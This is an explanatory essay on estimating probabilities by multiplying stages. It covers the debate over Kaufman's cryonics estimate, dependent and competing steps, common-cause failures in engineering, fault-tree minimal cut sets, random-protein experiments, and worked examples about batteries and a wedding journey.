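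Multiplying the 31 chances of success gives 0.18%, or 1 in 567. Many of the individual estimates were not very pessimistic. The geometric mean is about 82%, but the total is tiny because there are so many numbers to multiply. Four of the items were just "other", with failure probabilities of 35%, 30%, 40% and 5%. Without those four, the total would have been 1 in 147.

Readers made many of the objections that Yudkowsky later put on his list. Some said the risks were correlated. One pointed out that if a cryonics company had no room, another could take the body, as companies had done for each other before. The same reader found it strange that the analysis could only move the answer downwards, since anyone who raised one probability could split that item into more steps. Kaufman replied that looking at details usually lowers an estimate because people start out too optimistic. One answer was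 that if you can predict which way further thought will move your estimate, you should have moved it already. That is a good objection to a predictable fall, but it applies equally to the optimism Kaufman described, so someone who knows she starts out too hopeful should lower her first guess before going through the details.

Kaufman answered Yudkowsky's charges in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original post said. For instance, he gave only a 5% chance that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because he expected computers to be cheap and powerful by that stage. He is right about this, although readers can still doubt that he adjusted every number far enough.

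Kaufman also denied that he had left out any important alternative. His list assumed that people would revive him as a computer simulation. He gave reviving the body less than a 0.1% chance of working because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are toxic. If he is right, leaving it out made almost no difference. One of his earlier readers had thought that physical revival was not much less practical than simulation, so this dispute is about biology and future technology. Kaufman accepted part of the charge about middling probabilities. His first version had so many "other" items that they alone gave about a 75% chance of failure, and he had since corrected this. He denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before building the model.

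### Six people answer the same questions

In December 2012, Kaufman put a shorter list of 24 questions to five other people on a bus from New York. He explained that each answer should assume that all the earlier steps had succeeded. Everyone decided on an answer before anyone shared theirs, and he tried to vary who spoke first. Kaufman (2012), in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, gives the results, including his own:

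| Person | Total chance of failure | Chance that freezing can't preserve everything needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 35% | 0% |
| Jim | 80% | 35% |
| Mick | 89% | 15% |
| Julia | 96% | 60% |
| Ben | 98% | 33% |
| Jeff Kaufman | over 99.9% (1 in 1,500 succeeds) | 95% |

A person can still reach a high estimate from a long list of stages. Kelly's 65% chance of success works out at an average of 98.2% for each of the 24 questions, so at least one person was willing to use probabilities close to 1. The other five all ended at 20% or less. This may be because they were reluctant to give extreme numbers, or because cryonics is unlikely to work. We can't tell which from six people on the same bus, and nobody has yet revived a frozen person, so there is no outcome to check the estimates against.

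The breakdown did help them find where they disagreed. Kaufman differed most from the others on whether present freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. He had become much more pessimistic after reading a neuroscientist's comment that freezing destroys information at the connections between brain cells. He put the chance of failure at this step at 95%, while Ben put it at 33%. Using Ben's figure would have raised Kaufman's total from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 112, which was still below his threshold for signing up.

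Kaufman's spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*, includes a shorter list from a reader who sorted the risks into eight categories and got a 71% chance of failure. But the reader also thought Kaufman's numbers were far too pessimistic and chose lower probabilities of failure, so his higher chance of success doesn't show that the length of Kaufman's list caused the low answer. A fairer test would randomly give people long or short versions of the same list and compare their totals.

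### Whether to avoid the method

Yudkowsky advises against ever estimating a probability this way. He says he has "never once seen it actually work" as a way to discover the truth, even when it supported conclusions he agreed with. He doesn't recommend correcting the answer upwards either, because he doubts that allowing for the bias would be enough to give good estimates. He sees some value in listing what could go wrong and planning for it, as long as nobody multiplies guessed probabilities for every item.

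Kaufman replied that two examples were too few to judge the method, and asked for more cases in which it had succeeded or failed. Only one of Yudkowsky's two cases has a known result, and Silver's low estimate has other possible explanations. Kaufman's own example of the method succeeding is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying for it. If 20% of visitors choose a product and 30% of those pay, 6% of visitors become customers. He says these estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly, but he gives no figures.

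Funnels show that multiplying conditional rates can work well, but they are weak support for multiplying many guesses about an event that has never happened. A business can usually measure its rates from thousands of earlier customers, and it can check that nobody pays without first choosing a product. Silver had only a few past nominations to learn from, and Kaufman had no past revivals.

Guessing the final probability directly, without multiplying, does not remove the problem. Anyone who gave Trump a 75% chance in March 2016 implied two probabilities for the last two stages that multiply to 75%, even if they never wrote them down. Direct guesses can also be badly wrong. Those that Kaufman heard before he made his list differed by a factor of at least 500,000.

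Yudkowsky's evidence justifies distrusting a low probability that comes from multiplying a long list of guesses, but it is too thin to justify banning the method. A forecaster can guard against the errors he describes by writing down a direct estimate before making the list. If the product is much lower, she can look for stages the outcome doesn't need and estimate each later stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded. She can also merge neighbouring stages and estimate them as one. For example, in August 2015 Silver could have asked how often past candidates who led after the early states went on to win the nomination, instead of making two separate guesses of 50%.

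## How to handle steps that depend on each other

Success at one step usually makes success at the next more likely, even when the first success doesn't help cause the second. The steps often share a cause, such as a capable team or a problem that turns out to be easy, and each success is evidence that the cause is present.

### Six steps in an easy or a hard world

Suppose a company wants to make batteries from a new material and must complete six steps, from a working cell in the laboratory to a product on sale. If the material is stable (the easy world), each step has a 0.9 probability of success. If it is unstable (the hard world), each step has a 0.3 probability of success. Nobody knows yet whether the material is stable, and the two worlds are equally likely. Within each world, the steps are independent.

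The probability of any one step, taken alone, is the average over the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Multiplying six of these gives 0.6⁶ = 0.047, or 4.7%. This is wrong, because the company doesn't get a new material at each step. All six steps happen in the same world, so the forecaster has to multiply within each world and average afterwards:

Easy world: 0.9⁶ = 0.5314

Hard world: 0.3⁶ = 0.0007

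Both together: 0.5 × 0.5314 + 0.5 × 0.0007 = 0.266, or 26.6%.

The chain rule gives the same answer if each factor takes account of the earlier successes. After one success, the probability of the easy world is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75,

and the probability of the second step is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. A success is three times as probable in the easy world as in the hard one, so each success triples the odds on the easy world. They start at 1 to 1 and go to 3 to 1, 9 to 1, 27 to 1 and, after four successes, 81 to 1. That is a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%, and the fifth step then has a probability of 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.3 = 0.893.

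| Step | Probability of the easy world, given the earlier successes | Probability of this step, given the earlier successes | Probability that all steps so far succeed | The same with 60% at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 89.8% | 26.6% | 4.7% |

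The company can infer from the four successes which kind of material it probably has, but the successes don't make the material any more stable. Five heads in a row from a coin known to be fair provide no such information, because everyone already knows what kind of coin it is.

The correction matters more when the possible worlds differ more. If each step had a probability of 0.65 in the easy world and 0.55 in the hard one, a single step would still have a probability of 0.6, and the correct total would be 5.2%, only slightly more than 4.7%. A commenter on LessWrong gave an example at the other extreme, a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The probability of drawing 100 blue beans is 1/3, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying 100 factors of 1/3 gives about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

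A shared cause also makes it more likely that every step fails. If the six steps were independent, the probability of all six failing would be 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. With the shared cause, it is 0.5 × 0.1⁶ + 0.5 × 0.7⁶, or 5.9%. So if the company had six separate products and needed only one to succeed, assuming independence would make it too confident.

### Steps that compete for one budget

Dependence can also run the other way. Suppose that each of the company's six steps needs a grant from the same fund, and that a step succeeds if it gets one. The fund has ten equally good applications, including these six, and will pay for exactly six of the ten. Each step alone again has a probability of 0.6, so naive multiplication again gives 4.7%. But each grant leaves less money for the others, and the correct product is

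6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6 × 1/5 = 1/210, or 0.5%.

After four successes, the fifth step has a 2/6 (33%) chance, compared with 89.3% in the battery example. If the fund could pay for only five applications, each step alone would have a 50% chance, but the whole sequence would be impossible.

Engineers distinguish between positive and negative dependency. The textbook *Risk Assessment* calls a dependency positive if the failure of one component makes another more likely to fail. Positive dependency is probably more common among the steps of a forecast, but a forecaster should check whether the steps draw on the same money, staff or time, which can make the dependency negative. Both kinds can occur together, as when a company's early steps go well and it learns something good about its material, but may have spent most of the budget it needs for the later steps.

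### Correlation or missing alternatives

Critics of multiplying stages often complain that it leaves out other routes to the outcome. *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that this matters less than underestimating the correlation between the stages, because when the steps are broad premises, the outcome will seldom happen without them. The post's main example is a report by Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of several premises about AI takeover.

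If all the listed steps happen in 80% of the cases where the outcome does, leaving out the other routes makes the estimate too low by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. In the battery example, treating the steps as independent makes it too low by a factor of 5.7. Leaving out the other routes would cause as large an error only if at least one listed step was missing in more than four out of five cases where the outcome happens.

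That can easily happen when the steps are narrow. For example, 84% of the 20-flip sequences that contain three heads in a row don't have heads on all of flips 5, 6 and 7. The author's ranking of the two errors is therefore plausible for a short list of broad premises, but it doesn't apply to a detailed story.

The author describes two ways people underestimate the correlation. One is a failure of the inside view, which means predicting from one's own understanding of how something works. A person's general beliefs shape their answers at many steps. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in technology may think both that AI will be hard to align with human intentions and that it could take over quickly. When that person imagines that one of their predictions has failed, they tend to change the prediction but keep the general belief behind it. In the battery example, someone making this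 mistake would suppose that four steps had succeeded but still think the material had a 50% chance of being unstable.

The other is a failure of the outside view, which means judging by the track record of similar predictions. The author points out that people often estimate such probabilities because somebody else disagrees with them. If the early steps succeed against the estimator's expectations, that is evidence for the other person's view as well as against the estimator's own. The author compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. The trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for the four bets were unrelated. The losses are little evidence about Boeing itself, but they suggest that market prices are more accurate than the trader's judgment. The author thinks this failure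 is the biggest cause of low estimates.

The battery numbers also fit this case. Suppose one forecaster thinks every step has a probability of 0.3, and a rival thinks it is 0.9. If the first forecaster uses only her own view, her total is 0.07%. If she allows a 10% chance that the rival is right, her total becomes 0.1 × 0.5314 + 0.9 × 0.0007, or 5.4%, about 74 times as high. After four successes, she should be 90% sure that the rival is right.

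This argument needs a rival who expected the particular steps to succeed. Each share's daily price shows a trader exactly what the market predicted. Someone who only thinks an outcome is likely by some route earns much less credit when the early steps of one route succeed. The author admits that even with a suitable rival, it is hard to adopt their judgment about the next step without knowing the reasons behind it.

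### The reviewers' answers

The post includes a small piece of evidence from reviewers of Carlsmith's report, who gave their own probabilities for its six stages. The author converted these to logits (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1) and calculated how the answers for each pair of stages correlated across reviewers. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the probability of two or fewer negative ones would be 0.4%.

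The author warns readers to give this almost no weight. Each stage appears in five of the 15 correlations, so the correlations are not independent and the 0.4% does not come from a valid test. The probability of the data under a hypothesis is also not the probability that the hypothesis is true. The author left out one reviewer, split another's combined estimates evenly across several stages, and wondered whether the result would have gone into the post if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

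Even a reliable correlation would not show that the reviewers made a mistake. If half of a group of battery experts are certain that the material is stable and answer 0.9 at every step, while the other half are certain that it is unstable and answer 0.3, their answers at different steps correlate perfectly. Yet each expert multiplies correctly given their beliefs. The correlation shows that general outlook affects answers at many stages, but not whether people conditioned each answer properly on the earlier ones.

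When combining the experts' answers, the order of averaging and multiplying matters. Averaging their probabilities at each step gives 60%, and multiplying those averages gives 4.7%. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives totals of 53.1% and 0.07%, which average 26.6%. The second method is correct if both halves of the group are equally likely to be right.

### The claim about logical inductors

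The author also offers a mathematical result about logical inductors, which are systems that assign probabilities to logical statements and revise those probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on a given day is the probability the system assigns to the statement that day. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits with limited risk. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to plan the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

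For the post's claim, take an efficient procedure that produces an endless list of statements ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, all of which could be true together. Write Pₙ for the system's probabilities on day n. Then

Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n grows.

Given that the first n statements are true, the system eventually assigns the next one a probability close to 1, however unlikely that statement was on its own.

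The proof combines two theorems from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The first is that a logical inductor that supposes the first n statements on day n behaves like one that has the whole list among its axioms. The second is that a logical inductor's probability on day n for the nth item in an efficiently produced list of provable statements approaches 1 as n grows. Every statement on the list is provable once the list is among the axioms, and the list remains efficient to produce if it starts from ψ₂ instead of ψ₁. The second theorem therefore applies to the list starting from ψ₂, and the claim follows.

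A related theorem concerns the infinitely many axioms of set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that if a system gave each axiom an independent 50% chance, the probability that all of them hold would be zero. In the long run, a logical inductor gives all of them together a probability above zero, if they don't contradict one another. By the chain rule, this is possible only if the probability of each axiom, given the earlier ones, approaches 1 as the list goes on.

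These results support raising the estimate for the next step after a series of successes, but they don't determine by how much, because they describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. *Logical Induction* also proves that a logical inductor remains one if its probabilities are changed on any finite number of days, so it could give any probabilities for the six steps of a forecast. There is also no general method for calculating how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable statement.

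The post's claim also assumes that every statement on the list is true. Forecasters usually have to judge processes that succeed often but not always. In the battery example, the probability that the next step succeeds approaches 90% as successes accumulate, but never exceeds it.

### Common-cause failures in engineering

Engineers face the same problem when they install backup parts. A machine that has three pumps but needs only one stops when all three fail. The probability of that can be far higher than the product of the pumps' individual failure probabilities, because a single cause can disable several pumps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

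In lecture slides, Zio (2025) considers a system of identical parts that works as long as any one of them does. Each part fails with a probability of 0.2. If 15 parts fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 0.2¹⁵, or about 3 in 100 billion. But the parts all need the same power supply, which fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The system's probability of failure is therefore at least 1 in 100,000, about 300,000 times the first figure, and adding a sixteenth part would barely reduce it.

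Many analysts handle this with the beta-factor model, a method that the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. They assume that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts, and that the remaining failures are independent. Suppose each of two pumps fails with a probability of 1% and β is 10%. Then the probability that both fail is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108,

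or about 0.11%. Assuming independence would give 0.01%. A third pump would reduce the correct figure only to about 0.10%, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. To find such causes, analysts look for what the parts have in common, such as their design, their location or the people who maintain them.

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, from Miami to Nassau on 5 May 1983, shows how this can happen. According to *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a summary by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the plane was carrying 172 people when one of its three engines lost oil pressure about 20 minutes after take-off. The crew shut that engine down and turned back. The oil warning lights for the other two engines then came on, and both engines stopped within about five minutes of each other. The plane descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about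 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine. It landed on that engine alone, and nobody was hurt.

If each of the three engines had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, all three would fail on one flight in a trillion. But NTSB investigators found that mechanics had left the rubber sealing rings off a magnetic plug in each engine, so the oil leaked out. Mechanics regularly removed these plugs to check for bits of metal, an early sign of engine trouble, and this routine exposed all three engines to the same mistake.

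Eastern had already had 12 cases of oil loss on the same type of engine in less than two years, according to an NTSB safety recommendation letter. Three of them happened because mechanics had fitted the plug without its rings. Multiplying that rate by itself for three engines would still have given a tiny number. The useful question was whether the same mechanics, following the same routine, could make the same mistake on every engine of one plane.

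### Estimating the shared cause first

A forecaster can borrow the engineers' approach and estimate the shared cause separately. For the batteries, she would first estimate the probability that the material is stable. She would then estimate the probability of each of the six steps twice, once for a stable material and once for an unstable one, and combine the results as in the two-world calculation. This avoids the hardest part of the chain rule, which is imagining a surprising run of successes and working out how far it should change her mind. In the battery example, someone who makes only half of each correct adjustment when using the chain rule gets 12.0% instead of 26.6%.

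It also shows her where more research would help most. Nearly all of the 26.6% comes from the easy world, so the answer depends heavily on how likely that world is. The total falls to 10.7% if the material has a 20% chance of being stable, and rises to 42.5% if it has an 80% chance. A laboratory test of the material might therefore help more than a careful study of the sixth step.

Her estimate can be too high if she invents a very easy world and gives it too much weight. She can check for this by working out what her numbers imply for a single step. If they imply 60% for the first step and she believes 40%, she has to change something. The steps may also depend on one another within each world, for instance because a good manager would help with all of them. She can then divide the worlds again, but each division adds more numbers to guess.

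When a forecaster can't identify the shared cause, she can go through the steps in order and ask what she would believe after seeing the earlier ones happen. It helps to write down the most likely explanation for those successes before choosing the next probability. If her probabilities stay level from step to step, as Silver's did for Trump, she should have a reason to think that she would learn nothing from the successes.

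The effect of past success on the estimate also depends on what the next step requires. Another LessWrong commenter discusses a team of AI developers that notices and fixes three problems, one after another. That record is a good sign that the team can fix a fourth. But the team failed to prevent any of the three, so the same record should lower the estimate if the next step requires preventing a problem.

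## How to estimate whether a sequence contains its key steps

The chain rule gives the right probability for any list of steps, as long as the forecaster estimates each step's probability given the earlier ones. But the forecaster still has to decide which steps to list. In a forecast written as a story, key steps and incidental details can look much the same, and the story usually covers only one of the ways the outcome could happen.

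### From a story to its key steps

A forecaster can turn a story into an estimate of its outcome as follows:

1. Fix the outcome and its deadline.
2. List the events in the story.
3. Strike out each event whose absence would leave the outcome standing.
4. Widen each remaining event to the broadest one that would do the same work.
5. Estimate the probability that all these key steps happen, using the chain rule.
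6. Look for other routes to the outcome, add their probabilities and subtract the overlaps.

An estimate starts with the outcome and its deadline because they determine which events matter. A council vote next year may be a key step if a town wants a bridge by 2035, but not if it can wait until 2050.

Striking out events one at a time is safest, because some are unnecessary only while another remains in the story. Suppose the vicar and the caretaker both bring keys to the church. The story still works if one of them forgets, but not if both do. After striking out the vicar's key, the forecaster tests the caretaker's key against what is left of the story and finds that she has to keep it. She can then widen it to "someone has a key".

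Widening should stop just before the event is no longer enough. In the bridge story, "a national grant pays half the cost" becomes "the council finds the money", which could also happen through a loan or a local tax. "The council looks for money" would be too wide, because the council could look and find none.

### A journey with two roads

Nadia's sister is getting married at three o'clock on Saturday, in a town a few hours' drive away. A friend predicts eight details of the journey. Nadia's brother will drive, her cousin will come along, they will leave between 10:00 and 10:15, and they will take the coast road. On the way they will stop for coffee and buy flowers. They will park beside the church and find Nadia's aunt already there. If the details are independent and each has a 50% probability, the probability that all eight are correct is 0.5⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4%.

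The outcome is that Nadia reaches the church by three. She can drive herself, so it doesn't matter whether her brother drives. The cousin, the coffee, the flowers, the parking space and the aunt don't matter either. That leaves two steps, the departure between 10:00 and 10:15 and the coast road, which together have a probability of 25%.

Both of these are narrower than they need to be. Nadia has a 90% chance of leaving by 11:00, which would give her enough time even with a few stops. She also doesn't have to plan on the coast road, as long as it is open when she needs it, and there is a 70% chance that it will be. The probability of this route is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%.

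There is also a road through the hills, which is open with a probability of 60%, independently of the coast road. Nadia can check which roads are open before she chooses. The probability that at least one is open is

1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.88,

and the probability that she arrives in time is 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792, or 79.2%.

| What the forecaster estimates | Probability |
|---|---|
| All eight details | 0.4% |
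| Leaving between 10:00 and 10:15 and taking the coast road | 25% |
| Leaving by 11:00 with the coast road open | 63% |
| Leaving by 11:00 with at least one road open | 79.2% |

The friend's story remains very unlikely, and Nadia will probably still get to the wedding.

This calculation would be too optimistic if the same bad weather could close both roads. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a storm that closes both, and that the figures of 70% and 60% already allow for it. On days without a storm, the coast road is then open with a probability of 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, and the hill road with a probability of 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The probability that Nadia arrives in time is

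0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.25) = 0.698,

or 69.8%. Each road is open as often as before, but the hill road is less useful as a backup because it is often closed on the same days as the coast road. In the worst case, the hill road is never open when the coast road is closed, and the total is 63%, as if the hill road didn't exist. In the best case, the two roads are never closed on the same day, and the total is 90%.

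A shared cause can also raise the probability. If Nadia leaves late only on stormy days, leaving late doesn't lower her chances, because both roads are closed on those days anyway. Her total probability is then 0.8 × 0.969, or 77.5%.

### Adding several routes

Nadia has two routes in the sense of sets of key steps. One is leaving on time with the coast road open, and the other is leaving on time with the hill road open. For any two routes R₁ and R₂,

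P(R₁ or R₂) = P(R₁) + P(R₂) − P(R₁ and R₂).

Without the storm, this is 0.63 + 0.54 − 0.378 = 0.792, as before. The overlap is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378 because both routes use the same departure. Using 0.63 × 0.54 as the overlap would count the departure twice and make the total too high, at 0.830.

For three routes the formula is

P(R₁ or R₂ or R₃) = P(R₁) + P(R₂) + P(R₃) − P(R₁ and R₂) − P(R₁ and R₃) − P(R₂ and R₃) + P(R₁ and R₂ and R₃).

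If all three routes succeed, adding the single terms counts that case three times and subtracting the pairs removes it three times, so adding the last term restores it once. With more routes, the signs keep alternating, so we add the single routes, subtract the pairs, add the triples, subtract the fours, and so on, a method called inclusion–exclusion.

Suppose Nadia can also catch a train if she leaves by 11:00, and the train has an independent 50% chance of running. The three single terms add up to 1.62, the three pairs add up to 0.963, and the triple is 0.189. The total is 1.62 − 0.963 + 0.189 = 0.846, or 84.6%. Stopping early would give a bad answer, either 162% after adding the single terms or 65.7% after subtracting the pairs. In general, stopping after an addition gives a total at least as high as the correct one, and stopping after a subtraction gives one that is no higher.

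The formula soon becomes too long to use by hand. It has 7 terms for three routes and 1,023 for ten. Three heads in a row can start in 18 places in 20 coin flips, so the formula for that case would have 262,143 terms.

It is often easier to take the routes in order and count each one only where the earlier ones have failed. For the two roads, this gives 0.7 for the coast road plus 0.3 × 0.6 for the hill road when the coast road is closed, which is 0.88 again. The forecaster also has to estimate how likely the second route is *given that the first has failed*. With the storm, this probability is only 25% instead of 60%, because a closed coast road often means there is a storm. The sum is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 69.8% again.

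Two limits help catch mistakes. An outcome is at least as probable as its most probable route, so Nadia's chance can't be below 63%. An outcome also can't be more probable than a step required on every route. Nadia has to leave by 11:00 whichever route she takes, so her chance can't be above 90%, however many roads there are.

### Minimal cut sets in fault trees

Engineers use the same reasoning to estimate how likely a system is to break down. They draw a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and the failures that could lead to it underneath, connected by gates. An AND-gate means that every failure below it has to happen to cause the event above it, and an OR-gate means that one is enough.

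The standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), grew out of a course for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of component failures that causes the top event if all of them occur. A minimal cut set is therefore a route to a breakdown, and each failure in it is a key step. As with key steps in general, if one of the failures doesn't occur, the top event won't happen by that combination, though it may happen by another.

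One of their examples is a reactor's water supply, in which water flows through a valve and then through either of two pumps. The reactor gets no water if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are the valve alone and the two pumps together. If the valve has a 0.1% chance of failing and each pump independently has a 2% chance, the probability of no water is 0.1% + 0.04%, or 0.14%, ignoring the overlap, which is too small to matter.

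The same top event can have a more complicated tree. Write C for the failure of the valve, and A and B for the failures of the pumps. Vesely and colleagues start with a tree that amounts to

(A or B or C) and (C or (A and B)).

Multiplying this out gives five combinations: C alone, A with B, A with C, B with C, and all three. Since C is enough by itself, adding A, B or both to it makes no difference. Engineers drop these longer combinations under a rule called the law of absorption, which leaves C alone and A with B. Applying the rule is like removing incidental details from a story.

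The minimal cut sets don't depend on how someone draws the tree, as long as the logic is the same. This is an advantage over a list of stages, which a forecaster can make longer by splitting a stage in two. If two forecasters tell different stories but agree on which combinations of events would be enough, they will end up with the same routes. They still have to agree on how far to break events down. An engineer could break a telephone down into its parts, its screws or even its molecules. For calculating a probability, Vesely and colleagues recommend stopping at parts for which the engineer can get failure data. A forecaster can similarly stop at events for which she has some evidence.

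Engineers also look for minimal path sets, the smallest sets of failures whose absence guarantees that the top event won't happen. The water supply won't fail if the valve and one pump work. A forecaster can similarly check her answer by considering the opposite outcome. Nadia misses the wedding if she leaves late (10%) or if both roads are closed (12% without the storm). The probability of at least one of these is 0.10 + 0.12 − 0.012, or 20.8%, which agrees with her 79.2% chance of arriving. If a forecaster estimates success and failure separately and the two don't add up to 100%, at least one of her estimates is wrong.

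When failures are rare, engineers often add the probabilities of the cut sets and ignore the overlaps. Vesely and colleagues say the result is within about 10% of the true probability when each event has a probability below 0.1. This is right for two or three independent events, but the error grows with the number of events. The probabilities of ten independent failures at 9% each add up to 90%, but the probability of at least one failure is 61%. The error is always an overestimate, which is cautious when estimating the chance of an accident. A forecaster has no such reason to prefer a high answer, and the routes she considers are often not rare.

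NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation put the probability of mission success so low that NASA stopped doing this kind of analysis. Until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, it relied on methods such as listing the ways each part could fail and what would follow. This resembles Yudkowsky's later advice to list what could go wrong without multiplying guesses. After Challenger, NASA came to think that it needed probabilities as well, and it used them more.

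The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) teaches analysts to use minimal cut sets to check whether a fault tree is right, find a system's weak points and work out how much each basic event matters. Nadia can similarly compare how much each of her steps matters. A guaranteed departure by 11:00 would raise her chance from 79.2% to 88%, and a guaranteed open road would raise it to 90%.

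### Random proteins that bind ATP

Nobody can run the future many times and count how often an outcome occurs, but biologists can do something close to this with proteins by making trillions of random ones and testing them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and cells normally use 20 kinds. A chain of 80 amino acids therefore has 20⁸⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁴. If every amino acid is equally likely at every place, the probability of getting one particular sequence is about 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁴. According to *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins*, a collection with one molecule of each possible sequence of 100 amino acids would be larger than the known universe.

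Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, searched about 6 trillion random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, for ones that bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They attached each protein to its own mRNA, the genetic message that specifies its sequence, so that they could keep the proteins that stuck to ATP, copy them and test them again. As Brem reported in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (2001), 6.2% of the proteins bound ATP after eight rounds. Those rounds had enriched the mixture for proteins that bind ATP, so the 6.2% doesn't show how common such proteins were at the start.

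The search found four new ATP-binding proteins in a collection of 6 trillion, or 1 in 1.5 trillion. The published estimate is higher, about 1 in 100 billion (10¹¹). At that rate, the collection would have contained about 60 such proteins, so the estimate is right only if the search missed about 14 out of every 15. Some losses are likely, since a protein had to stick to ATP in repeated rounds to be found. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* gives a figure of about 1 in 10¹², which is closer to the direct count. Chance adds more uncertainty, because the search could easily have found two or eight proteins instead of four.

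These differences hardly affect the comparison with an exact sequence. If 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins binds ATP, a random protein is about 10⁹³ times as likely to bind ATP as to have any particular sequence. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the factor is still 10⁹⁰. The four proteins also appear to be unrelated, so they seem to be separate ways to bind ATP rather than small variations on one sequence.

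The collection contained about 5 in every 10⁹² possible sequences. The estimate can still be useful, just as an opinion poll can measure the views of a large country from a small random sample. A poll's accuracy depends mainly on the size of its sample. But the search could find only a few of the routes, and most of the others remain unknown.

A random protein is still very unlikely to bind ATP. As Szostak said in ASBMB's *Close to a miracle*, "Getting function from randomness is hard." The chance of finding one that binds ATP depends on how many are tried. If 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins works, a million have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including at least one that does. A hundred billion have a 63% chance, and 6 trillion are almost certain to include one.

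The result also depends on what counts as working. Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds appear to use their attached mRNA to bind ATP, so 100 billion proteins without attached mRNA might include none that work. The researchers later improved one of the proteins through mutation and further selection, but Chaput and Szostak report in *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability* that it still dissolved too poorly for them to study its physical properties. A protein that binds ATP in this experiment may therefore be far from useful to a cell.

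Sequences with other functions occur at different frequencies. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* cites a 2019 experiment in which about 1 in 10⁸ random chains of 50 amino acids lodged in cell membranes and kept out an antibiotic. It calls both this function and ATP binding undemanding, and argues that their frequencies don't apply to enzymes, which need particular chemical groups in precise positions. *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries* describes a search of about 100 million random genes that found some that protect bacteria from a virus. If such genes were as rare as ATP binders, a collection of that size would have only a 0.1% chance of containing one.

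Keefe and Szostak measured how much the probability of an exact sequence can understate the probability of an outcome, for one outcome in one kind of experiment. They did not test the procedure for finding key steps. They could test whole proteins and count the ones that worked, so they didn't have to know which amino acids were incidental. A forecaster usually can't run a test like this, so she has to reason about the steps.

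### Mistakes that make the estimate too high

Removing an event or defining it more broadly can't lower the probability of what is left. Adding another route can't lower the total probability either. Someone who wants a high estimate can therefore keep making these changes until she gets one, just as a motivated sceptic can keep adding stages to get a low one.

The forecaster may miss a step that the outcome needs. Nadia's chance is 79.2% only if she can find out which road is open. If she can't, and always takes the coast road, it is 63%. In the water supply example, an engineer who thought only about the two pumps and forgot the valve would estimate a 0.04% chance of failure instead of 0.14%. Stories often leave such steps out because the writer takes them for granted. To look for them, the forecaster can imagine that every step on the list has happened but the outcome still hasn't, then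 ask what went wrong.

The forecaster may also define a step so broadly that it is no longer enough to produce the outcome. Replacing "Nadia leaves by 11:00" with "Nadia leaves on Saturday" might raise the probability of that step from 90% to 99%, and the total to 87.1%. But if she leaves at two in the afternoon, she will miss the ceremony. It would be the same mistake to use the protein result as an estimate for enzymes, because a protein that binds ATP doesn't necessarily do useful chemistry with it.

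Some routes that a forecaster imagines don't work. The train raised Nadia's chance to 84.6%, but if the timetable shows that it arrives at four o'clock, it adds nothing, however likely it is to run. A route described only by a phrase such as "or she could go by train" is easy to believe because nobody has looked at its steps. A forecaster should therefore list the key steps of each extra route as carefully as those of the original story.

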